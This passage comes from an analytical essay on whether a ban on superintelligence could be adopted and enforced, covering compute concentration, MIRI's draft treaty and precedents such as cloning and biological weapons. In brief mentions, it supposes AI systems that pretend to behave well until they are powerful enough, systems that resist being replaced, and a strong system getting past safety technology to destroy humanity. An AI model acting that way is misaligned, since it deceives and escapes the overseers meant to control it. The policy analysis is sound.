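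The same influences also don't reach everyone. American law applies directly to American developers, while Chinese developers answer to another government and can buy some of their chips from Huawei. Legally, it may be more accurate to think of the developers as two groups than as a dozen independent companies. That makes agreement easier in one way, since two governments could bind most developers, but both would have to be willing.

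### How many can build

The n in the formula counts only those able to build superintelligence, and nobody has shown that anyone can do that yet. The best available substitute is the number of organisations that can train the most advanced current models. Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers, all of which belong to American companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's laboratory 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI.

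Others have much less. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay considers three ways in which a developer might overcome a tenfold disadvantage:

- It could invent better methods, but richer developers can run more experiments and pay researchers more.
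- It could copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy its methods too.
- It could train its model on the outputs of a leader's model, a technique loosely called distillation. This helps the most, and might cut the compute required several times over.

The essay concludes that these methods probably don't close the whole gap, though it admits that the evidence is limited.

The gap in results is smaller than the gap in spending. Every model to reach the frontier since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of only seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. A reasonable count is therefore about five developers at the frontier and several more within about a year of it.

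Ownership of the hardware is concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's AI compute. This concentration could help governments enforce a ban. But although the share owned outside these five companies fell from 37 to 29 percent, the amount still grew if the world's total rose by more than about 28 percent. OpenAI's own computing power grew roughly seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025.

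### Why the number is likely to grow

A developer that never catches up with the leaders can still become able to build AI+. The frontier keeps advancing, but the capability needed for AI+ is presumably fixed, and reaching a fixed level takes fewer resources as methods improve.

Epoch AI's figures give an idea of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on Epoch's index of capabilities. In December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 146 after about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth as many. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell by at least a factor of five in 33 months, or a factor of about 1.8 a year. The true rate could be higher, since DeepSeek's model was much more capable than GPT-4. Some of the saving may not come from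 better algorithms, because developers can also save compute by training on the outputs of larger models, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing with Claude.

The supply of chips is also growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more computing power than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

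Suppose AI+ needs 100 times as much compute as some developer has. If better methods halve the requirement every year and the developer's compute doubles every year, it will have enough in a little over three years. If a refusal stops the research but the developer keeps buying chips, it will take between six and seven years. If both stop, the developer will never have enough. A refusal that covers only the final step therefore becomes harder to sustain over time, because n rises while everyone is refusing to take that step.

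In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will have taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and between 45 and 148 will have taken more than 10²⁶. It also projected that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. One company can train dozens of models, so there will be far fewer developers than models.

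Developers can also spread the capacity by publishing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about three months in October 2025, and at six to seven months for hacking abilities in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten. Some of these estimates may be too low, because developers who use distillation may tune their models for particular tests.

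Downloading a model does not enable someone to train a better one unless the model can do the design work itself, as Chalmers expects of AI+. Anyone with enough hardware to run a published AI+ would then count towards n. The hardware might not be a barrier for long, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics chips have matched frontier models within a year. But developers choose whether to publish, and Meta and Alibaba have recently moved towards keeping their best models closed.

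A refusal by the leaders would slow everyone else down. Developers who lag by seven months are building on work that others have already done. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have no better model to distil and no new method to copy, and would have to do the remaining research with much less compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* also says that the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow in the next two or three years, and that leaders who use their own models for research could widen it. The number of developers at the frontier might therefore stay at about five for a while, or fall.

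Over decades, a larger n is much more likely, so a refusal needs the fewest participants now, when many people still think the danger is remote or exaggerated. Later, there may be better evidence of the danger, which would lower p, but more actors would have to heed it. To keep the chance that anyone builds at 10 percent, p would have to fall from about 2 percent with five independent actors to 0.2 percent with 50. Evidence that persuasive is hard to imagine, so a lasting refusal would need common rules as well.

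### A single willing machine

In the extreme case, a single actor is certain to go ahead. Chalmers imagines a defender of the singularity replying that motivational defeaters cannot prevent it if people create even a single AI+ that greatly values the creation of greater AI+. That system would build a successor, which would presumably build another, however reluctant people and other machines might be.

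Chalmers answers that this may well be right if the willing system is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be able to control it and could block the path to AI++. He adds that the outcome depends on the motives and abilities of future systems, which are hard to predict.

If the first AI+ can restrain all the others, and wants to, only its own motives matter, which can greatly change the odds. Suppose each of 20 AI+ systems independently has a 10 percent chance of valuing successors in this way. The chance that at least one does is 88 percent, but the chance that the first does is only 10 percent.

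Both conditions are demanding. An AI+ that does not want to build a successor may also not want to stop others from building one. The first AI+'s aims are also unlikely to be random, since the people who build it may be those keenest to go further, and they could give it the same aim. It could also design a successor without valuing one for its own sake, simply by following its owners' instructions. But even if a willing system does come first, "inevitable" is too strong, because by Chalmers's own capacity principle the system would also need favourable circumstances, including chips and electricity, which people might still be able to withhold.

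## How a ban could be adopted, enforced and kept

Withholding chips and electricity from a willing builder requires a rule and someone to enforce it. A majority's disinclination can therefore become active prevention only if governments adopt a ban, catch violators, and keep the ban in force for as long as anyone could build the forbidden systems.

### The cultural plateau

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. The science needed to build extremely powerful AI might prove too hard. Humanity might ban research into it. Such AI might exist but have no goal that leads it to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system that has such a goal. They call the ban a "cultural plateau" because progress levels off for social rather than scientific reasons.

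They want a ban to protect humanity for thousands of years, so they look for an equilibrium, an arrangement that sustains itself. This is a stricter test than defeating Chalmers's forecast, since a ban would need to last about four centuries at most to do that.

The narrowest ban would keep current AI systems and forbid more powerful ones, but Cappelen and his co-authors worry that the line between the two would be fuzzy. A wider ban would cover all machine learning, on the theory that the danger lies in optimisation algorithms. The widest would outlaw artificial computation, including programming languages. Only the widest ban would clearly cover all the routes to AI that Chalmers considered, such as brain emulation, and it is very hard to imagine anyone voting for it.

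Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. First, there is no global consensus that AI threatens humanity's existence. They quote a 2024 interview in which Amodei said there was no emergency, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". Second, governments and companies are tempted by what AI can do for them, and engineers enjoy making it more powerful. The temptation grows as people build AI into their work and institutions, and may reach a point of no return. Third, even parties who all thought the risk too high might fail to agree on a ban, because they are in a race.

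The first obstacle is easier to overcome than it was, since Amodei himself now wants the industry to slow down, but the second is harder because AI companies have since raised and earned so much money.

Cappelen and his co-authors suggest three ways to overcome these obstacles. First, arguments might persuade people, as they eventually did about slavery, or leaders might ban powerful AI to protect a status quo that favours them. Second, AI systems might persuade people, perhaps because the systems don't want to be replaced by improved versions. Third, accidents might convince people that AI is too dangerous and give governments an obvious target for a ban they could agree on.

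### Accidents as a trigger

An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. Large accidents are rarer, though, and the largest would leave nobody alive to adopt a ban. A near miss might be enough to prompt one. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 only partly met the three conditions. AI agents clearly carried it out, but nobody died, and stronger safeguards looked like an adequate remedy. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have since introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but neither country has enacted one.

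Cappelen and colleagues note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. But they also note that cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and governments have banned neither cars nor most of the devices that pollute. None of the successful cases of restraint has influenced technology for a thousand years.

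If accidents can lead to a ban, preventing them can make a ban less likely. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and his co-authors therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban. They add that people who take this idea seriously may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for harm afterwards to licences that prevent it, because licences leave fewer accidents to learn from.

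This preference is the most questionable part of the proposal. Licensing is also a step towards a ban, since it gives a regulator the staff, information and legal power to refuse permission. A government that relied on lawsuits would have to create all of these during a crisis.

### Job losses as a trigger

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply in the same journal, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred accept that a ban may be necessary but doubt that accidents will produce one. The companies that profit from AI can describe a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, and a huge one may come too late. There may be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. They also doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed.

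Sterri and Skjelbred expect more from anger over lost jobs. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and it affects people who would never join a campaign about extinction. Unions are obvious members of such a movement, and small businesses might join if AI threatened them too. But Sterri and Skjelbred think the losses would have to come quickly. If jobs disappeared slowly, some workers would find new ones, governments would make small concessions, and the remaining unemployed might blame themselves for not retraining.

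They therefore conclude that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that this is "ethically dubious" but consider it better than exploiting accidents, because societies generally let firms replace workers with machines. They also warn that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, raise the risk of war, or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The strategy would need one group to speed up automation while another organised the workers it harmed, and it might fail if the public found out.

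In their response, Cappelen and his co-authors say that they never proposed causing accidents, only making use of ones that happen. They also give three reasons to doubt that unemployment would lead to a lasting ban. First, they know of no good example of labour unrest that led to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. The closest case is New Jersey's law against drivers pumping their own petrol, which they attribute to worries about automation. Second, unrest in one country has little effect on policy in another, since unemployed Americans have hardly any influence over the Chinese government. Third, the faster businesses adopt AI, the harder it becomes to remove.

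The last doubt matters less for a ban on superintelligence, which could leave existing systems in place. A more serious problem is that a labour movement might get the wrong thing banned. Unemployed drivers have a reason to oppose self-driving lorries, which pose little danger to humanity, but no such reason to oppose a laboratory whose most advanced model has replaced nobody. Sterri and Skjelbred note that a ban on *using* AI would probably not stop research into more dangerous systems. They answer that investors will not finance such research for long without products to sell, so the job losses should come first. That is plausible, but the timing of the ban would then depend on the labour market rather than on the danger.

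### Why caution may not produce a ban

Even without a disaster, governments might adopt a ban if they followed the precautionary principle, which roughly says to avoid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, explains that this may not work, because the result depends on whether a government assesses each decision separately or the whole series together. Suppose a government rejects anything with a 1 percent risk of extinction, and each new model adds a risk of 0.1 percent. Every model would pass, but 20 of them together would carry a risk of about 2 percent.

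Vredenburgh also thinks accidents give poor warning of dangers that build up gradually. Before the financial crisis, banks reduced their cash reserves for years. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. Societies that depend on AI could weaken in the same way, and she suggests testing their resilience as central banks now test commercial banks.

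She adds that a regulator who relaxes safety rules in the hope of a useful accident faces a moral problem, because this treats the accident's victims as a mere means. A regulator who doesn't intend any accident avoids this problem, but then it is a matter of luck whether an accident of the right size occurs.

Cappelen and colleagues agree with Vredenburgh about the politics but not about the principle. They argue that this year's progress makes next year's more likely, so a careful decision-maker should count the later risks too. At some point the accumulated risk becomes too high, even if nobody can say exactly when. Lawmakers often deal with this kind of vagueness by choosing a number. A speed limit works even though there is no exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous, and a treaty could limit AI in the same way.

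### A draft treaty

The most detailed attempt to do so comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries stopped but did nothing about others.

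They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is closer to Chalmers's AI+ than to his AI++. But they want to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research. That point comes before Chalmers's first stage, which he calls AI.

The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and to the number of chips in one place. The draft measures chips against the Nvidia H100. These are the main rules, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes them:

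| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training a model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Monitored facilities only |

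These limits are strict. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the draft would allow for any new model. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will have made models of any given size more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If training uses half of that capacity, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, ten weeks to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored laboratory could therefore break the rule on further training within a few months, but would need years to train a large model from scratch.

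Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track, because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close. Inspectors would have physical access to the large data centres and check whether the chips were training new models or only running approved ones. Any facility they could not verify would have to shut down.

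Because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, the draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Scher and his co-authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop, so governments could check compliance largely through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign of forbidden research.

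A council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. A technical body under it would carry out inspections and update the limits. A country asked about a suspected violation would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed the violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a project to build superintelligence. They would have to limit the harm, explain their reasons publicly, and stop when the project stopped. This makes the threat in Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence strategy part of a treaty, with rules about when to carry it out.

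Countries outside the agreement would face the same penalties without having had a vote. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could also attack a project there. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join because they would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

The weakest point may be enforcing the rules against the two countries that wrote them, China and the United States. According to MIRI, the council decides unanimously and approves the short-notice inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The other would still have its spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. But the final penalty against a nuclear power is the same threat that Rendall and colleagues found hard to believe.

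MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests they start by jointly promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure and by tracking the chips in each country. In a second stage, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has promised to announce its training runs or to limit them.

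### Hidden chips, cheaper training and ordinary research

A secret data centre is the most obvious threat to such a treaty. Scher and colleagues think large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet but could appear once governments understand the stakes, and they give this as one reason to act soon. They reject a system in which countries simply declare their chips, since each side would assume the other was hiding some.

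A developer could break the treaty's central limit with a small fraction of the chips now in use. At the rate assumed above, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day and match GPT-4's training in less than four weeks. Those chips would amount to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Matching GPT-4 is not dangerous in itself, and a secret project to surpass the best current models would need far more time or chips. Even so, if inspectors accounted for 99 percent of a large company's chips, the rest could be enough to break the limit many times a year.

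Inspectors could also misjudge how chips are being used, even if they could track every one. Scher (2025) acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that benign AI work is difficult to distinguish from dangerous work.

Falling compute needs are a greater long-term danger. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast. After t years it would be

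16 / 3^t H100s

This limit falls to a single H100 after about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the limit would reach the level of a home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. A single new idea can also reduce the computing needed by as much as several years of gradual progress would. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by an estimated factor of seven. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

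This is why they want to restrict research, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". The restrictions would have to work almost perfectly for a refusal to last centuries. Even if the computing needed to build superintelligence fell by only 1.5 percent a year, it would fall a hundredfold in 300 years. An approach to AI unlike today's might need much less computing from the start, and limits on chips would then do little to prevent it.

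Much of the burden would fall on ordinary researchers. A well-funded university laboratory owns about sixteen H100s, which cost around half a million dollars in 2025. The laboratory could keep them, but adding a seventeenth would mean moving the cluster to a monitored site. It would also need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10²² operations. The draft protects narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and industrial automation, but some of the research it forbids, such as work on more efficient chips, has many uses besides superintelligence. The draft acknowledges that the treaty would also give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and hurt financial markets, but presents these losses as preferable to a 10 percent chance of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent could reasonably disagree.

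### Relinquishment and the totalitarian objection

The argument over whether a free society could enforce such a ban is older than the draft. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. Alarmed by a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, he called for people to give up developing certain technologies altogether. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including machines as intelligent as people. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, but he feared that individuals or small groups could misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so one mistake could spread.

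Joy saw "relinquishment", including limits on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, as the only realistic alternative. The American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him. He expected verification to be difficult but possible, and wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

Kurzweil answered in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He shared many of Joy's fears and supported giving up specific technologies that were especially dangerous, such as machines that could replicate themselves in the natural environment. But he objected to broad relinquishment for three reasons. It would deprive people of cures and wealth. It would require a totalitarian system, because progress towards intelligent machines comes from thousands of small, useful advances in many fields, and a government would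 have to suppress them all. And it would not work, because the least responsible people would continue development underground while responsible scientists lacked the tools to defend against them.

The strength of Kurzweil's second reason depends on what builders need. If they need only knowledge, as Joy feared, a government can stop them only by watching everyone who might have it. But the most advanced AI of 2026 is more like the nuclear weapons in Joy's comparison. Building it takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a few expert teams, and a government can monitor those without watching the whole population. Kurzweil's objection becomes stronger as the computing requirement falls. If someone could train superintelligence on a home computer, a government would have to inspect people's homes or give up the ban.

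Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise computing, but reply that racing is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research without being a dictatorship. This comparison is more reassuring about controls on chips than about controls on research, because few people need to publish the design of a bomb, while a restricted paper on efficient training might interest anyone who writes software.

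Kurzweil is partly right about the underground. A ban stops law-abiding developers first, so whoever remains is likely to be less careful. But a secret project would have to do without investors, rented data centres, open recruitment and the published work of the leading laboratories. That would slow it down, and the delay might give the authorities time to find it.

### Whether a ban must be perfect

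A ban on superintelligence fails if even one violator succeeds, whereas a law against theft can be useful even if many thieves do. The ban can survive any number of attempts, as long as someone stops each one before it is finished. How long a violator needs therefore matters as much as how closely others are watching.

Suppose that a secret project takes T years and that the authorities have a chance d of finding and stopping it in each year. The chance that it finishes is

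(1 − d)^T

The table shows this for several values, along with the chance that at least one of ten independent projects succeeds. Ten projects would mean one attempt every 30 years for three centuries. The figures are only illustrations.

| Years needed | One project, d = 30% | Any of ten, d = 30% | One project, d = 50% | Any of ten, d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 99.9% | 25% | 94% |
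| 5 | 17% | 84% | 3% | 27% |
| 10 | 3% | 25% | 0.1% | 1% |

Even mediocre inspectors will probably catch a single project that takes ten years. If a project takes only two years and people keep trying, even good inspectors will eventually miss one. If the authorities also need a year to stop a project after finding it, they have only one year to find a two-year project. With a yearly detection chance d of 50 percent, that delay doubles the project's chance of success from 25 to 50 percent.

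The best argument for a harsher treaty than MIRI's is that it could lengthen the time a country would need to build superintelligence after breaking the agreement. In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues leave existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI, and they admit that a country that openly broke the agreement might therefore need little time to build superintelligence. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Dismantling them could thus make the treaty far safer with the same inspectors, but countries would have to give up much more, and fewer would sign it.

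A country could also leave legally. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members would try to make sure the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A small country might have to comply. If the United States or China left, the other would probably have to choose between using force and racing to build superintelligence.

The draft's restrictions are meant to be lifted once alignment research has a long record of success and the world has strong controls on misuse, which could take decades according to the draft. Such a long pause would defeat Chalmers's forecast only if these conditions remained unmet for centuries. Sterri and Skjelbred likewise count temporary moratoria as bans and would prefer reliable alignment to a permanent ban.

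A ban that lasted for centuries would have to survive many chances to end it. MIRI's draft has a review conference every three years, or 100 in 300 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the agreement could have no more than about a 0.7 percent chance of collapsing in each three-year period. A taboo might be more durable than a treaty, and Cappelen and colleagues hope that research into powerful AI could one day seem as unacceptable as human cloning. But if an accident created the taboo, later generations would have to maintain it without having experienced one, and they would see less of the danger if the ban worked well.

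## Technologies that people declined to develop

Cappelen and colleagues' comparison with human cloning assumes that people can permanently reject a technology. Many technologists have denied this. The media scholar David Karpf opens *the myth of technological inevitability* with a typical example from 1998, when Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel said, "Whatever can be done, will be done." If Grove was right, a ban on superintelligence could only delay it.

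### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) put the idea more carefully in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Lack of funding or interest can delay a capability. But as instruments and general knowledge improve, people will either reach it by another route or find that the neglected route now takes very little effort. The falling cost of training AI models is an example.

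Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might remain out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop the only technology that could provide it, even if the rest of science continued. A permanent refusal to build superintelligence could be an exception of the second kind. Giving up AI alone would not count as ceasing development efforts, because that condition covers science and technology as a whole.

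Chalmers's forecast can fail even if Bostrom's conjecture is true. The conjecture sets no deadline, so a ban that lasted four centuries and then collapsed would defeat the forecast without contradicting the conjecture. Bostrom also points out that people who obtain a capability need not use it. They might know how to build AI+ but not build it, which is what Chalmers means by a defeater.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg notes that the conjecture can't be literally true of every machine, since there are more possible machines than resources to build them. The important question is whether an advanced civilisation could achieve any significant capability it wanted. He adds that the wish might belong to just one person or a small group. This makes the conjecture a greater threat to a refusal to build a technology, because the refusal has to bind everyone able to build it.

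### The evidence against inevitability

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies" because most possible machines are worthless. She argues that superintelligence would also be worthless if asking it to do something would probably destroy the world. That danger would remove the economic motive to build it, but only for builders who believed the danger was real.

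Grace also lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns. For about three decades from the 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, bacteria that kill about 500,000 people a year. Even without opposition, useful ideas can go undeveloped for a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace's examples show that economic forces are weaker than people often assume. But people went on to use many of the technologies she lists, such as nuclear energy and fracking, so her examples are better evidence for delay than for refusal.

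Her colleagues at AI Impacts set a stricter standard in their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. For the project, Jeffrey Heninger investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers with a disease.

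The most striking example is geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Dozens of governments could afford that, and any of them could act alone, yet none has deployed it. Climate scientists and activists have largely prevented even research on it by treating it as taboo. But after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

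In a comment on his continuing survey, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counted about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which needed further study. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), published by Verfassungsblog, mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Concern about danger was only one reason for abandoning such projects; others were high costs, political instability and quarrels between officials. Maas thinks that genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure was decisive in a few cases. These cases are the best precedents for a deliberate refusal.

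### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Researchers in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many people expected a human clone to follow soon. Karpf recalls that *Wired* magazine's February 2001 cover story predicted one within 12 months. Those who wanted human cloning included Richard Seed, a physicist who announced that he would clone a human before any law could stop him; the Raelians, a religious group that believes in extraterrestrial creators; and a rich father hoping to replace his dead son. They had to forgo a new way of having children, and perhaps a business selling it.

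Governments refused to fund human cloning, and many banned it. Karpf thinks the ordinary demands of science also did much to stop it. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A university team trying to clone a human would have had to deceive its ethics board for years, and all its members would have risked their careers. Private investors dislike research when they cannot estimate its odds of success. Sandberg offers a simpler explanation, that very few people wanted clones. If he is right, the bans succeeded because few people were tempted to break them.

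People have refrained from cloning humans for almost 30 years. In 2002, a company linked to the Raelians claimed to have produced a cloned baby but offered no proof, and nobody has confirmed a birth since. For part of that time, though, cloning a human may not have been possible. Scientists first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and according to The Guardian, human cloning has been technically possible for over a decade.

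Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. It could prevent some inherited diseases and might one day enhance healthy people, so it has more potential customers than cloning. In December 2015, an international summit of scientists declared it irresponsible to produce edited babies before resolving questions of safety and public consent. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

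The norm against gene-edited babies survived because one violation did limited harm, and the punishment may have discouraged others. If someone violated a refusal to build superintelligence, there might be no chance to restore it. AI Impacts draws the same distinction between AI and nuclear power. Two power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, so limiting their number helps, but a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world.

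### Biological weapons

Armed forces had a stronger reason to want biological weapons, which can kill many people cheaply. The United States gave them up in 1969, and a convention banning their development, production and stockpiling opened for signature in 1972. One reason was revulsion at spreading disease deliberately. Another was doubt about their military value, since an epidemic is hard to aim and can infect the side that starts it. The United States also had less need for them because it still had nuclear weapons.

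The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials voiced suspicions the following year, but the convention had no inspectors who could settle the matter, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit to the programme until 1992.

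The convention had by then been in force for 17 years. In the model of secret projects used earlier for an AI ban, a programme with a 30 percent chance of being discovered and closed each year would have had only a 0.2 percent chance of lasting that long. The real yearly chance must have been far lower. Outsiders could suspect the Soviet Union fairly easily, but they could not force a nuclear power to close its laboratories. A ban on superintelligence would face the same problem if the United States or China broke it.

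The ban on biological weapons is now 54 years old and still has no inspection system. Sandberg thinks the taboo and general political agreement nevertheless seem to be limiting the weapons' spread, at least for now.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might create a new infectious disease or give bacteria genes that cause cancer. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked laboratories around the world to put off certain experiments. The request went to the scientists who wanted to do this work, and as far as anyone knows, they complied.

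The pause in some genetic engineering experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with safety rules that matched containment to the estimated danger. The scientists still ruled out some of the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. By 1982, patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

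Asilomar only delayed the research, so it is a good precedent for the slowdown that Amodei wants but offers much less support for a lasting refusal. The scientists found it easy to stop partly because they expected to start again, and their rules helped make the technology acceptable.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Human immune systems might fail to recognise it, and natural predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants without much resistance.

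In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, and published a 299-page technical report on the danger. Several of them had previously considered creating such organisms a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. By 2025, almost everyone in the field thought mirror life was "a very, very bad idea", according to the synthetic biologist John Glass, quoted in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). These scientists changed their minds because of evidence and argument, before any accident, which is rare among the cases here.

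They are also giving up little. Mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body does not break them down easily, but chemists can produce those molecules without a living mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, adds that mirror bacteria seem to lack substantial benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage.

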